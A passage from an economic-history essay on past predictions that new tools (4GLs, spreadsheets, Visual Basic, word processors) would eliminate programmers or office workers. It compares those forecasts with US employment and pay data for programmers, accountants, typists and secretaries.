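Butler Cox calculated what the gains would mean for an imaginary computing department that spent 36 per cent of its budget on developing systems, 12 per cent on maintaining them and 52 per cent on running them. If it kept all its developers, it would build nearly four times as many systems over five years, and its total costs would grow by a factor of more than 2.5, mainly because it had more systems to run. If it built only as many systems as before, its costs would be 24 per cent lower by the end, entirely because it would employ fewer people.

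As in Bessen's rule for whole industries, the outcome depended on how much more software the company would pay for. The insurance market Lloyd's shows why demand could grow so much. It had wanted one system for a long time but rejected every quotation until FOCUS let its own department offer an acceptable price.

The consultants expected most companies to choose something between the two extremes. They advised managers to recruit for business knowledge. At Morgan Stanley, nearly half the developers already had banking qualifications. Experience of COBOL in a large conventional team, they wrote, would be "a definite disadvantage". They expected some programmers to be unable or unwilling to retrain, and advised managers to move them to maintenance or let them leave. They thought those who did adapt would probably need higher pay to keep them from going elsewhere. This was advice to employers,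 not evidence of how many programmers lost their jobs.

### "A profession with no future"

On 4 September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran an article about programming headlined "a profession with no future". The blog post *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* reproduces it. In the article, the specialist Ezra Ben-Kochav argued that 4GLs, application generators and "artificial-intelligence languages" needed much less professional knowledge and halved the time a project took. He also cited American studies that found fewer students were choosing computer science, and he attributed the decline to falling demand for people in the field.

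Ben-Kochav was right about the students. According to the US Department of Education, American universities awarded about 11,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1980 and 42,000 in 1986. The number then fell by about a third, to 27,000 in 1990. Since most of the class of 1990 had started college around 1986, interest must have dropped before the article appeared.

But the demand for programmers had not fallen. Leon's figures, from a household survey, show 341,000 American programmers in 1980. The same survey, with slightly different job categories, counted 443,000 in 1983 and well over half a million in 1990. The number of systems analysts roughly doubled between 1983 and 1990. Programming employment grew more slowly than in the 1970s, which may have discouraged some students. Universities were also short of computing teachers in the early 1980s, and many departments restricted admission.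 Writing from IBM in the early 1990s, Nichols reported in *The Demand For Human Resources and Skills in the 1990s* that demand for computing professionals was still strong despite a recession.

A student who believed the headline in 1987 would therefore have avoided a growing occupation. Enrolment is a poor test of the end-of-programming prediction because the prediction itself influences whether students enrol.

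The most successful language of this kind is SQL, which people use to query databases. Richard Hipp, who created the SQLite database, recalls in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies used to pay COBOL programmers to write such queries. Hipp says SQL took over that work, but the programmers did not disappear and their job only "changed a little bit". SQL was meant to let people manage without programmers, and many analysts and managers did learn it, but it also became a standard part of a programmer's training and a skill programmers were paid for.

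### The spreadsheet

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first popular electronic spreadsheet, for the Apple II in 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983 and sold to businesses in huge numbers. In a spreadsheet, the user types numbers and formulas into a grid of cells. When a number changes, the program recalculates every cell that depends on it.

Suppose an accountant is planning sales, costs and profit for the next 12 months, assuming that sales grow by 2 per cent a month and costs are 60 per cent of sales. If the manager asks what would happen if sales grew by 3 per cent a month, an accountant working on paper has to recalculate 33 of the 36 figures, all except those for the first month. An accountant using a spreadsheet changes the growth rate in one cell, and the spreadsheet recalculates the figures.

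A spreadsheet's formulas are a program, though few of the people who write them would call them that. The accountant specifies how the figures relate to each other, and the software works out the order of calculation. This is non-procedural programming, as in a 4GL, but it is easier for amateurs because they can see every intermediate result and are automating arithmetic they already know how to do. COBOL's designers had hoped that managers would read programs written in English, but with spreadsheets managers wrote programs themselves, in a notation that looked like their ledgers.

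So the amateurs' version of the prediction came true for a large class of calculations, yet programmers lost very little work. Few companies would have paid a programmer to build a 12-month sales plan. The spreadsheet mostly replaced pencils, calculators and clerical time. It also let people make plans they hadn't bothered with before, because each new assumption had meant hours of arithmetic.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

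If the spreadsheet destroyed jobs, the losses should appear in accounting employment. These rounded figures come from the US household survey, which revised its job categories in the early 2000s.

| Occupation | 1985 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 2.0 million | 1.1 million | −44% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.3 million | 1.8 million | +41% |
| Financial managers and management analysts | about 0.5 million | 2.1 million | nearly fourfold |
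| All occupations | 107 million | 151 million | +41% |

People who expect AI to create jobs often cite the first two rows as proof that the spreadsheet eliminated routine work and increased demand for skilled work. The figures only partly support this. The number of accountants grew no faster than total employment, so their share of American jobs did not change. The spreadsheet did not ruin the profession, but these figures don't show that it caused a boom.

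The spreadsheet was also probably not the main reason bookkeeping jobs declined. About 1.7 million bookkeeping clerks remained in 2000, when spreadsheets had been common in offices for more than fifteen years, and about two-thirds of the decline came after that. Bookkeepers mainly record payments and invoices, while spreadsheets are best for analysing figures already recorded. Accounting packages, electronic payments and online banking automated the recording, and they spread later than spreadsheets.

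The spreadsheet more plausibly explains the growth in financial managers and analysts, who spend much of their time on the kind of calculation it made quick, but deregulation and the growth of finance must also account for some of the increase. Few of the new jobs can have gone to former bookkeepers, since many employers wanted a degree and bookkeeping had never required one.

### Errors in amateurs' spreadsheets

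When people who were not programmers began to program, they also became responsible for finding the mistakes. In 1987 Polly Brown and John Gould, researchers at IBM, asked nine experienced spreadsheet users to build three spreadsheets each. The users were confident that their work was correct, but 44 per cent of the spreadsheets contained mistakes the users had made, in formulas or elsewhere. The users did little planning and spent little time checking their work.

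Nine people is a small sample, but later audits of spreadsheets that companies were using also found errors in most of them. Even a careful user who gets 99 formulas out of 100 right has only a 37 per cent chance of producing a spreadsheet of 100 different formulas with no errors, if the mistakes are independent. Professional programmers make mistakes at least as often when they first write code. But their employers usually expect them to test it, and may have a colleague review it, while an accountant's spreadsheet can go straight into a budget.

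## Visual Basic

Spreadsheets let office workers automate their own calculations, but anyone who wanted a program with its own windows and buttons still needed a skilled programmer. Microsoft released Visual Basic in 1991 to make such programs easier to write. Both professionals and amateurs used it, and American employment in computing doubled in the 1990s.

### Programming Windows before 1991

Microsoft Windows made personal computers easier to use but harder to program. An older program could display one question at a time and wait for each answer. A Windows program had to handle the user clicking any button, typing in any box or dragging another window across the screen at any moment.

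Windows reported each of these events to the program as a message. Programmers, who usually worked in the language C, wrote a long procedure that identified each message and responded to it. One message meant that part of the window needed redrawing, and the programmer had to write the code to redraw it. *Something Pretty Right*, Lucas's history of Visual Basic, notes that the standard guide to programming for Windows ran to more than 1,000 pages. *Programming Windows*, a history on the website Thurrott, quotes Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, calling Windows "very hostile to the developer".

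The visual half of Visual Basic began as a product for people who could not program. In 1987 the independent developer Alan Cooper heard a manager at Bank of America say that Windows had to suit all the bank's staff, from systems administrators to tellers. Cooper built a kit that let users design their own opening screen by dragging buttons and lists into place. Microsoft, which Gates had founded on BASIC, bought the kit. Gates later had his staff replace the kit's small command language with BASIC, to the horror of Cooper, who loathed the language.

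### A form with one button

Suppose a payroll clerk wants a window that calculates a week's pay. In Visual Basic, the clerk starts with a blank window, called a form. The clerk adds two text boxes (for the hourly rate and the hours), a button, and a label to display the answer, all from a palette, and names them txtRate, txtHours, cmdPay and lblPay.

Double-clicking the button opens an editor, where Visual Basic has already written the first and last lines of a procedure. The clerk types the line between them:

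```
Sub cmdPay_Click ()
    lblPay.Caption = Format$(Val(txtRate.Text) * Val(txtHours.Text), "0.00")
End Sub
```

Val converts the user's typed text to a number, and Format$ gives the result two decimal places. When the clerk runs the program, enters a rate of 10 and 42 hours, and clicks the button, the label changes to 420.00.

In C, the clerk would have needed dozens of lines to create the window, position each box, collect the messages and pick out the one for a click on the button. Visual Basic did all of that and redrew the window when necessary.

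The program still isn't ready for a payroll office. It ignores overtime, just as the COBOL sentence did. If someone types "forty" for the hours, Val returns zero and the label shows 0.00 without any warning. If someone types 1,000, Val stops at the comma and reads the number as 1. The clerk has to anticipate such mistakes and write code to catch them.

The program also loses its data when the user closes it. To keep records, the clerk must design a structure for the data. Each week's record needs its own copy of the employee's hourly rate, because if the program stores the rate only once, next year's rise will change what last year's pay appears to have been. When the overtime rule changes, somebody has to correct the program and carry the new version on floppy disks to every computer that runs it.

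### What Microsoft promised

*Happy (Belated) Birthday VB!* (Caudill, 2006) reproduces Microsoft's 20 May 1991 announcement of Visual Basic, priced at $199. In it, Gates said Microsoft had set out to create the "fastest, easiest way to program for the Windows environment". He expected buyers to include corporate programmers, consultants, software companies and "casual programmers".

In the announcement, Microsoft uses the phrase "without writing any code" only about drawing the visible parts of a program, such as buttons and menus. Microsoft explains that a programming language then makes those parts do something, so it was promising to make programming easier rather than to end it.

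Even the satisfied customers Microsoft chose to quote saw Visual Basic the same way, as a better tool for programmers. An analyst at Reuters said it had cut development time by more than half, and a manager at the Associated Press saw almost no learning curve for people who already knew BASIC.

The press was also enthusiastic, and PC Magazine gave Visual Basic an award for technical excellence in December 1991. In *Still alive and kicking*, a notice in COMPUTE!, Bechtold reported Gates's forecast that people would write many thousands of Windows applications with Visual Basic, which amounts to a prediction of more programming.

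Gloomier forecasts from the same years had little to do with Visual Basic. In 1992 the consultant Edward Yourdon published *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, which predicted a decline caused by foreign competition. Datamation's *American Programmers Still Alive and Kicking* recalls that Yourdon expected American programmers to die out by the end of the decade, but reports that nearly all those with training had jobs. Goodman (1996), in *The software and engineering industries*, an article in the US government's labour-statistics journal, took the threat from tools more seriously and wrote that they sometimes "drastically reduce the requirements for labor". But Goodman reported that jobs in computer services had grown about tenfold since 1972, to 1.0 million in 1995, despite a severe slowdown in the years just before.

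### Who used it

By 1998, according to Lucas, programmers used Visual Basic for two-thirds of all business applications on Windows PCs. Lucas writes that nearly 3.5 million developers worldwide used it at its peak, more than ten times as many as used C++, a successor to C. IEEE's *Visual BASIC* also gives 3.5 million and places the peak between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. Neither gives a source for the figure, and Lucas was writing for Retool, a company that sells a descendant of Visual Basic.

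The 3.5 million may be mostly professionals or may include many amateurs. For comparison, the United States alone had about 2.2 million programmers, systems analysts and other computer specialists in 1999.

Many of the professionals had worked on older machines. Cooper recalls that COBOL programmers were terrified by the spread of personal computers, and that Visual Basic became "their safety net". For years, people told him that it had saved their careers. These stories show that some established programmers could make the move, but not how many did, since those who failed to adapt had no reason to thank him. Software companies also used Visual Basic. Microsoft (1997) quotes the head of State of the Art, which sold accounting software, as saying that version 5.0 had let the company build large applications in record time.

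Other users taught themselves, often on a family computer, and some went on to program for a living.

Office workers used Visual Basic in Excel. In 1993 Microsoft added a version called Visual Basic for Applications, which could record a user's actions as code. An accountant who copied figures from 50 branch reports every month could record the steps for one report, then edit the code to repeat them for the other 49. It is unclear whether the 3.5 million includes people like this, most of whom would have called themselves accountants.

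### The trade in ready-made controls

The buttons and boxes on a form are called controls, and other companies could make new ones. On the day it launched Visual Basic, Microsoft (1991) announced a kit for making them. The idea came from Cooper's team. Microsoft's developers nearly dropped it to save time, but Gates delayed the release to keep it in.

Programmers could soon buy calendars, charts, data grids and barcode readers and place them on a form like any other control. Microsoft sold its own collection, with graphs and spreadsheet-like grids (Microsoft, 1992). Forty-five independent developers had announced more than 60 add-on products by the time Bechtold wrote about version 3.0.

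Controls divided the work between specialist programmers and their customers. The specialists wrote the controls in C, using the difficult techniques that Visual Basic let everyone else avoid. The customers assembled business programs from the controls without knowing how they worked. As an invented example, suppose a good data grid takes 1,000 hours to write and 2,000 companies buy it. Each company pays for about half an hour of the specialist's time, plus a profit. The control would eliminate almost two million hours of programming if every buyer would otherwise have written its own grid, but few would have spent 1,000 hours on one. Most would have used something cruder or abandoned the project, so the control probably made more programs worth writing.

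This trade also made programs depend on the makers of their controls. In 1995 Microsoft introduced a new type of control for 32-bit programs, which could not use the old type. Anyone moving a program to the newer system needed a replacement for every control in it, and might not get one if the original maker had gone out of business.

### Jobs and pay in the 1990s

*An Information Technology Labor Shortage?* (Levine, 2001), a report for the US Congress, gives yearly figures from the government's household survey. The pay figures are medians for full-time employees.

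| | 1990 | 1995 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 594,000 | 553,000 | 685,000 |
| Systems analysts, computer engineers and scientists | 605,000 | 933,000 | 1,549,000 |
| Weekly pay, programmers | $654 | $743 | $898 |
| Weekly pay, analysts, engineers and scientists | $744 | $872 | $1,008 |
| Weekly pay, all occupations | $415 | $479 | $549 |

Programming jobs grew by 15 per cent between 1990 and 1999, while the other computing jobs in the table grew by 156 per cent. *An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes* (Sargent, 2004) puts the combined total at 2.5 million in 2000, twice the 1990 figure.

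Part of the difference comes from how the government classified jobs. Levine explains that statisticians grouped new computing occupations with analysts and engineers, so the programmers' category left out much of the new work. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* applies one set of categories to 1990 and 2000. Between those years, the number of programmers fell by 6 per cent, from 707,000 to 663,000, while software engineers nearly tripled, from 244,000 to 719,000. Together the two groups grew by 45 per cent. In the Computer Boys blog post *How many programmers are there?*, a historian of computing doubts that any of the official counts are accurate, because people who write programs have never agreed on what to call themselves.

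Programmers' pay shows no sign that amateurs were undercutting professionals. Their weekly pay rose by 37 per cent between 1990 and 1999, compared with 32 per cent for all occupations. It rose slightly more slowly than the average until 1995 and faster after that. Employers paid more for people who designed software as well as coding it. In *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, which uses a separate survey of employers, programmers earned an average of $60,970 a year and software engineers who worked on applications earned $70,300.

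Programming was also fairly open to newcomers. In 1999 about 42 per cent of programmers had no bachelor's degree. In 1995 fewer than half of the programmers with a bachelor's degree had studied computing.

The boom that began just after Visual Basic arrived cannot all be credited to it, because the web and cheap personal computers spread in the same years and both created a huge amount of new work for programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed rapid growth in two computer-related industries in the late 1990s to the internet and to fears about the year 2000 problem. The whole economy was also expanding. *Employment in the 1990s* (2000) reports that American employers added nearly 21 million jobs during the decade.

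We also cannot blame Visual Basic for the weak market for programmers in the early 1990s. The number of programmers fell by 48,000 between 1990 and 1991, during a recession, when Visual Basic had been on sale for only a few months. The number then hardly changed until 1996. As with compilers, we cannot tell from national job counts how many programmers there would have been without Visual Basic.

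### How many amateurs there were

In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million end-user programmers by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) examined his method and found that he had actually estimated how many people would use computers at work. He had also assumed constant rates of computer use, apart from some undocumented adjustments.

Their own estimate, in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, combines government data on computer use with official forecasts of employment in each occupation in 2012. If forecasters expected an occupation to have a million workers, for example, and the trend suggested that 80 per cent of them would use a computer, it would add 800,000 to the total. They also looked at what people used their computers for, which gave four very different figures for 2012:

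| Group of American workers | Projected number |
|---|---|
| Computer users | 90 million |
| Users of spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million |
| People who would say they did programming | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million |

Amateurs would outnumber professionals by about 18 to one or about four to one, depending on who counts as an amateur. The larger ratio includes everyone who opens a spreadsheet, even people who only type in lists of names. Scaffidi and colleagues call this group potential end-user programmers. The smaller ratio counts only the 13 million who said they did programming. That figure is a better guide to how many amateurs programmed, but it depends on what people meant by programming, and all four figures are projections.

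### Whether amateurs took professionals' work

More than ten million amateurs cannot each have replaced a professional, because there were never that many professionals. Most amateurs also program for a different purpose. *End User Software Engineering*, a survey of research, explains that professionals are paid to deliver and maintain software, while end users write programs to help with some other job.

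Burnett and Scaffidi argue in *End-User Development* that professionals could not have met all these needs anyway, because users' tasks may change every month or even every day, and professionals know too little about each user's work and take too long to deliver. For example, by the time a programmer had learned what the accountant's 50 branch reports contained and found time for the job, the accountant would have needed something else.

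Amateurs probably did take some work from professionals, however. Levine cites a 1998 government article on why programmers' jobs had grown so slowly. Its reasons include packaged software, better programming tools, and users who "design, write, and implement more of their own programs". The article does not estimate how much each mattered. Even a small effect per amateur could add up. With ten million amateurs, saving one full-time programmer for every 50 of them would amount to 200,000 jobs, more than a quarter of the number of programmers in 1999.

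The prediction about amateurs partly came true again with Visual Basic, on a larger scale than with 4GLs. Most of what amateurs wrote was probably software that professionals would not otherwise have written. Growth elsewhere during the 1990s more than made up for any work that professionals lost to amateurs.

### Visual Basic .NET

In 2002 Microsoft replaced Visual Basic 6.0 with Visual Basic .NET, a new language built on the same foundations as C#, its rival to Java. It was more powerful but harder to learn, and old programs would not run in it without changes. Even the three-line pay calculator needed two. A label's Caption became its Text, and the first line of the procedure became:

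```
Private Sub cmdPay_Click(ByVal sender As Object, ByVal e As EventArgs) Handles cmdPay.Click
```

A clerk could guess what the old line meant but could hardly guess the meaning of the new one. Microsoft supplied a conversion tool, but Lucas calls it unreliable at best. Owners of large programs faced slow rewrites by hand, with many chances to introduce errors, and the new program would only do what the old one did.

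Lucas quotes David Platt, who taught programmers to use .NET, on why Microsoft did this. Platt thought nearly all Visual Basic programmers said little because they were content with what they had, while Microsoft listened to the 3 per cent who went to conferences and asked for advanced features. Microsoft's *Happy 20th Birthday Visual Basic!* (2011) refers more gently to the language's "awkward teen years".

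Many developers decided that if they had to start again, they would learn a language for the web instead. The research firm Evans Data estimated that use of all versions of Visual Basic dropped by 35 per cent between spring 2006 and winter 2007. The drop came four years after the new version, when companies were moving their software to the web anyway, so the broken compatibility was probably only one of the causes.

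COBOL programmers had more protection, because several manufacturers supported their language and no single company could replace it. Thousands of employers valued Visual Basic skills, but those skills depended on one supplier, Microsoft. It stopped supporting the Visual Basic 6.0 editor in 2008, but Windows 11 can still run programs written with it because many businesses rely on them. Excel also still includes Visual Basic for Applications.

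### Low-code tools

The closest successors to Visual Basic are low-code tools, such as Microsoft's Power Apps and Retool. Users assemble a program from ready-made parts on the screen and write code only where the parts aren't enough. Most of these programs run on the web or on phones, so they don't have to be distributed on floppy disks.

Lucas's case for such tools closely resembles Martin's 1981 case for 4GLs. The research firm IDC predicted that companies would develop over 500 million applications between 2019 and 2023, as many as in the previous 40 years, while Evans Data expected the number of developers to grow by only 20 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Both figures are forecasts, and Retool sells a product meant to address the shortage they imply.

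Retool presents its product as a tool for developers, who can add their own code, while Microsoft also markets Power Apps to office staff who have never programmed. It is unclear whether developers or office staff build more of the low-code software that companies use in 2026. In either case, someone still has to decide details such as whether last year's pay records should keep last year's hourly rate.

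## Word processors, typists and secretaries

Amateurs wrote a great deal of software with spreadsheets and Visual Basic, yet professional programmers still gained jobs. The number of typists in the United States, by contrast, fell from about a million in 1980 to about 50,000 now, although office workers almost certainly type far more than they did then. Managers, engineers and salespeople now do most of that typing themselves.

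### How an office produced a letter

In a large office of the 1950s, a manager usually dictated letters to a secretary or stenographer, who took them down in shorthand. Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* explains that Gregg shorthand, the best-known system, records sounds instead of spellings and abbreviates common words. Stenographers could write 100 words a minute with it, compared with about 30 in ordinary handwriting. But shorthand took months to master, and people who hadn't learned it couldn't read it, so the stenographer then had to type the letter. The manager read the typed page and marked any changes.

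Even small changes took a long time. A typist could erase a wrong letter, but an extra sentence moved everything below it, so she had to type the page again and perhaps the pages after it. A typist working at 60 words a minute takes ten minutes to type a 600-word letter. If the manager adds ten words near the beginning, she spends ten seconds typing them and another ten minutes retyping the original 600. The manager then has to read the whole letter again, because the typist may have made new mistakes.

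In 1964 IBM introduced the MT/ST, an electric typewriter that recorded each keystroke on magnetic tape. According to *A Brief History of Word Processing*, it was the first machine that let people edit typed material without retyping all of it or cutting up a coded copy. The typist backspaced over a mistake, typed the correction, put in a clean sheet and let the machine retype the page at about 175 words a minute. A 600-word letter took about three and a half minutes, and she could do something else while it printed.

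The MT/ST therefore removed most of the retyping. Dictating machines, which recorded the manager's voice for a typist to play back, had already made shorthand unnecessary in offices that used them. Someone still had to decide what the letter should say, and someone had to type it the first time.

### Typing pools and expensive machines

The MT/ST cost $7,875 in 1972, so it was worth buying only if somebody used it for most of the day. IBM and the office-management magazines therefore promoted the machine together with a new way of organising staff. Full-time operators in a central pool would take over the secretaries' typing, working from dictation that managers recorded by telephone. In the early 1970s, "word processing" meant this whole arrangement.

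Coast Federal Savings, a Los Angeles savings association with 700 employees and 35 branches, considered such a centre in 1974. EDP Analyzer (1977) reports that a team from Coast Federal and IBM recommended five typewriters that recorded on magnetic cards, a central dictation system, three "correspondence secretaries" and a supervisor. The team expected the centre to break even in its first year.

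Promoters of word processing often cited an estimate that a secretary might spend only 2 per cent of her time taking dictation and 19 per cent typing and proofreading. They took this as evidence of waste, but it also meant that word processors could replace little of her work. Even if they had eliminated typing, she would have kept about four-fifths of her work, whereas a typist in a pool would have had none left.

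Some people expected word processors to replace secretaries. Terp, the University of Maryland's magazine, quotes the New York Times on the launch of IBM's MT/ST: "It will also eliminate a lot of secretaries." A competitor of IBM ran an advertisement in the first issue of the feminist magazine Ms. with the slogan "The Death of the Dead-end Secretary" and promised that women would move from typing pools into positions of authority.

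One operator in Illinois described a different result in a letter to the trade magazine Business Automation. She had the lowest salary in her office and spent the day facing a wall, and two-thirds of the word-processing staff had left within a year. She also predicted that easy corrections would lead to endless rewriting, which was a better prediction than many of the experts made. Her letter is only one account, and may not reflect how most operators felt.

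In the late 1970s, companies such as Wang sold specialised computers with screens, on which typists could correct a document before printing it. Personal computers replaced these machines during the 1980s. By the end of the decade, most offices used typewriters only for forms and envelopes.

Personal computers also removed the economic reason for the typing pool. A manager might already have one for spreadsheets, so using it for letters cost little extra, and it didn't matter if nobody typed on it for most of the day.

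### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Experts had been predicting large losses of clerical jobs since companies installed their first office computers in the 1950s. But the number of clerical workers rose from 14.3 million in 1972 to 20.1 million in 1986, according to *Technological change and employment* (1987) by Mark, an official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mark explained that the volume of paperwork had grown and that computers had made it practical to produce reports that used to cost too much. The bureau still expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as employment in general.

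Hunt and Hunt (1986) reviewed the forecasts in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, written for a federal commission. They also found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. They expected average or slightly slower growth, and wrote that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase".

The main pessimists they reviewed were the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, who had published a study of automation in 1984. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would cut the time needed for a given amount of typing by 80 per cent, and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990. The same work would then need 56 per cent fewer typists. For secretaries, they assumed that 24 per cent typed full-time and the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. Typing would then be about 39 per cent of secretarial work, and word processors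 would save about 22 per cent of secretaries' hours.

Hunt and Hunt objected that the 80 per cent saving rested on a short, unsigned article in the trade magazine Administrative Management, which claimed that word processing could raise output by 500 to 1,000 per cent. The magazine's editor had used the same range to promote word-processing centres several years earlier, so it may have begun largely as a sales claim. Other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited had found smaller savings, of up to 50 per cent in a Wall Street law firm and 20 per cent in a research organisation.

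Hunt and Hunt also objected on economic grounds. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that well-run offices would not produce more drafts just because each draft cost less, but Hunt and Hunt thought extra drafts were one of the main reasons people bought word processors. They added that cheaper office work would lower the price of services such as insurance and increase demand for them. They also argued that an employer with only one secretary was unlikely to dismiss her because she had an hour or so to spare each day.

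The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also considered what would happen to women's office jobs. In *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), its panel did not expect widespread unemployment. Its "most plausible worst case" was that clerical jobs would grow only half as fast as total employment.

These are the forecasts for 1982 to 1995. The official projection and Leontief and Duchin's figures are as Hunt and Hunt report them.

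| Forecast | All clerical workers | Secretaries | Typists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | +26% | +30% | +16% |
| National Research Council, worst case | +10.5% | – | – |
| Leontief and Duchin | −1% | −7% (apparently including typists) | – |

None of these forecasts was a good guide to what would happen to typists, partly because the "clerical" category also included cashiers, bank tellers and postal workers. A forecast could be right about clerical workers as a whole but badly wrong about typists. Between 1972 and 1982, the number of clerical workers rose by 29 per cent while the number of typists fell by 8 per cent.

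The longer record supports the pessimists even on the total number of office jobs. Forked Lightning calculates that office and administrative support jobs peaked at 12.7 per cent of American employment in 1980 and had fallen to 6.8 per cent by 2022. Total employment grew by about 60 per cent in that time, so the number of these jobs fell by roughly a seventh.

Hunt and Hunt were probably right that the productivity claims were inflated, and right that people would want more drafts, but they wrongly assumed that clerical workers would type them. Their data could hardly have shown people typing their own drafts, since most of it ended in 1982, when Americans had only about a million microcomputers. They also doubted forecasts that relied on artificial intelligence, which they called "a technology which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s". They were right about that in the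 1990s, but typists lost their jobs even without artificial intelligence.

### Typists and secretaries since 1972

The government's household survey gives the longest record, although its categories have changed. Hunt and Hunt reproduce the figures for 1972 to 1982, which cover everyone in the occupation. The figures from 2000 onwards come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which leaves out part-time workers and the self-employed.

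| Year | Typists | Secretaries | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,025,000 | 2,964,000 | All workers |
| 1980 | 1,043,000 | 3,944,000 | All workers |
| 1982 | 942,000 | 3,847,000 | All workers |
| 2000 | 282,000 | 3,330,000 | Full-time employees |
| 2004 | 239,000 | 2,657,000 | Full-time employees |
| 2006 | 183,000 | – | Full-time employees |
| 2012 | 90,000 | – | Full-time employees |
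| 2019 | 36,000 | – | Full-time employees |
| 2021 | 23,000 | – | Full-time employees |
| 2025 | 48,000 | – | Full-time employees |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* puts the number of secretaries at 3,453,100 in 2024, the latest figure available. This figure comes from a different count than the 2004 one and includes part-time jobs, so comparing the two does not show that the number of secretaries has recovered.

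The exact number of typists is also uncertain. The 1980 census counted about 800,000, while the household survey for the same year found over a million. The increase from 23,000 in 2021 to 48,000 in 2025 is probably not a revival, because a sample survey is unreliable for such a small occupation. But no plausible error could explain the fall from about a million to a few tens of thousands.

Some typists simply acquired a new title. Job titles in offices have always been unstable, and the census did not use the word "secretary" until 1940. Between 1950 and 1980, the number of stenographers fell from 429,000 to 92,000 while the number of secretaries quadrupled, and many of the new secretaries were probably doing work that stenographers used to do. Peril recounts in a history of the job that most secretaries later began to call themselves administrative assistants.

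We can allow for changes of job title by adding the occupations together. In 1980 the household survey counted 5.05 million secretaries, typists and stenographers. In 2024 there were about 3.5 million secretaries, administrative assistants and typists, 31 per cent fewer, although total employment had grown by about 60 per cent. Typists changing titles within this group cannot explain the fall in the combined number.

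Official forecasters eventually recognised the decline but still underestimated it. The government table *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* projects a 39 per cent fall in the number of typists over those ten years and a 3 per cent fall for most secretaries. In the full-time series, the number of typists fell by 65 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* now projects a further fall of 34 per cent, from 40,400 in 2025 to 26,500 in 2035, the steepest decline projected for any occupation.

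### Why more text meant fewer typists

Nobody measured how many words American offices typed in 1980, but they almost certainly type many more today, partly because email has replaced many telephone calls and conversations. Under Bessen's rule, the number of typists' jobs should have grown if the amount of text grew faster than a typist's output per hour. But the rule assumes that typists do all the typing.

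In the first section, employment was L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity people want at price p and A is output per hour. Let s be the share of the text that specialists still type. Then

L = s · D(p) / A

Suppose, with invented figures, that an office produces 1,000 pages a week and each typist can type 100, so it needs ten typists. Word processors double each typist's output to 200 pages, and the office now produces 3,000 because drafts take less work. If typists still do all the typing, the office needs 15 of them, as an optimist would have expected. If managers type 90 per cent of the pages themselves, typists have 300 pages left and the office needs only one and a half typists. In that case, 85 per cent of the typists' jobs have gone although the office produces three times as much text. Even with this growth in output, typists lose jobs as soon as managers type more than a third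 of the pages.

Most managers were slow typists, and their time cost more than a secretary's. They accepted this self-service because word processors made typing mistakes much easier to fix. A mistake that meant starting the page again on a typewriter took a few seconds to correct on a screen.

This example uses invented times for a 300-word letter with one round of changes, and assumes that the manager's time costs three times as much as the secretary's. The manager takes six minutes to dictate the letter, two to read the draft and one to check any retyped copy. The secretary types 50 words a minute and the manager types 30. Correcting the letter on a screen takes one minute.

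| Method | Manager's minutes | Secretary's minutes | Cost in secretary's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation, secretary at a typewriter | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| Dictation, secretary at a word processor | 9 | 13 | 40 |
| Manager at a typewriter | 23 | 0 | 69 |
| Manager at a word processor | 13 | 0 | 39 |

It would be absurd for a manager to type letters on a typewriter, but on a word processor it costs nearly the same as having a secretary type them, even though the secretary is much faster. Any small further advantage then makes it better for the manager to type. A younger manager may have learned to type at school. A two-line email takes less time to write than to dictate, and nobody has to print it or address an envelope. The manager also doesn't have to wait for the secretary to return the typed letter.

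Attitudes changed as well. Peril notes that executives had once taken care to remain unable to type, and that this became harder to keep up in the 1980s, when typing turned into "keyboarding". Having a secretary had been a status symbol, but in 1997 Joel Kotkin of Pepperdine University said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fading Traditions* that having one "just shows what a dinosaur you are". The article links a forecast one-third fall in typists' jobs to young executives who typed their own letters.

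Typing became far more common as a task, even as the occupation of typist nearly disappeared. Occupational statistics show the loss of typists but not the typing that other workers took on, because an engineer who types for two hours a day still counts as an engineer.

By the 1990s, self-service had done much less harm to programmers than to typists. Managers could already compose the letters that typing pools produced, so they needed only a keyboard and some practice to type them themselves. Most managers could not have written the programs that professionals wrote, even with Visual Basic. Whether AI removes that difference is discussed later, in the comparison with AI.

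### What happened to secretaries and the women who typed

Secretarial jobs survived in large numbers because typing was only part of the work. Secretaries also answered telephones, opened the post, kept files, arranged meetings and dealt with visitors. *The Office*, a Time article on "rebel secretaries", quotes the director of instruction at the Katharine Gibbs secretarial schools, who said in the early 1970s that automation had reduced the time secretaries spent typing and filing, and that bosses increasingly treated them as administrative assistants. According to the article, this was true "only in relatively few cases" so far.

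The old methods continued for years alongside the new ones. In 1989 Pat Kennedy, a secretary for 36 years, told The Christian Science Monitor that word processing was the biggest change of her career. But she and her colleagues at a Boston property firm still took dictation by hand.

Automation later reached secretaries' other duties. Voicemail answered calls, people searched their own computers for documents, and shared calendars made meetings easier to arrange. Word processing had also made it practical for one secretary to work for several executives, so a firm could employ fewer secretaries without abolishing the job. Leontief and Duchin's assumptions imply that word processors save 16 per cent of the time of a secretary who typed for a fifth of the day. In an office with five such secretaries, each boss still needs a secretary, but if the bosses share, four can do nearly all of the work.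 Hunt and Hunt were right about the office with a single secretary but gave too little weight to sharing in larger ones.

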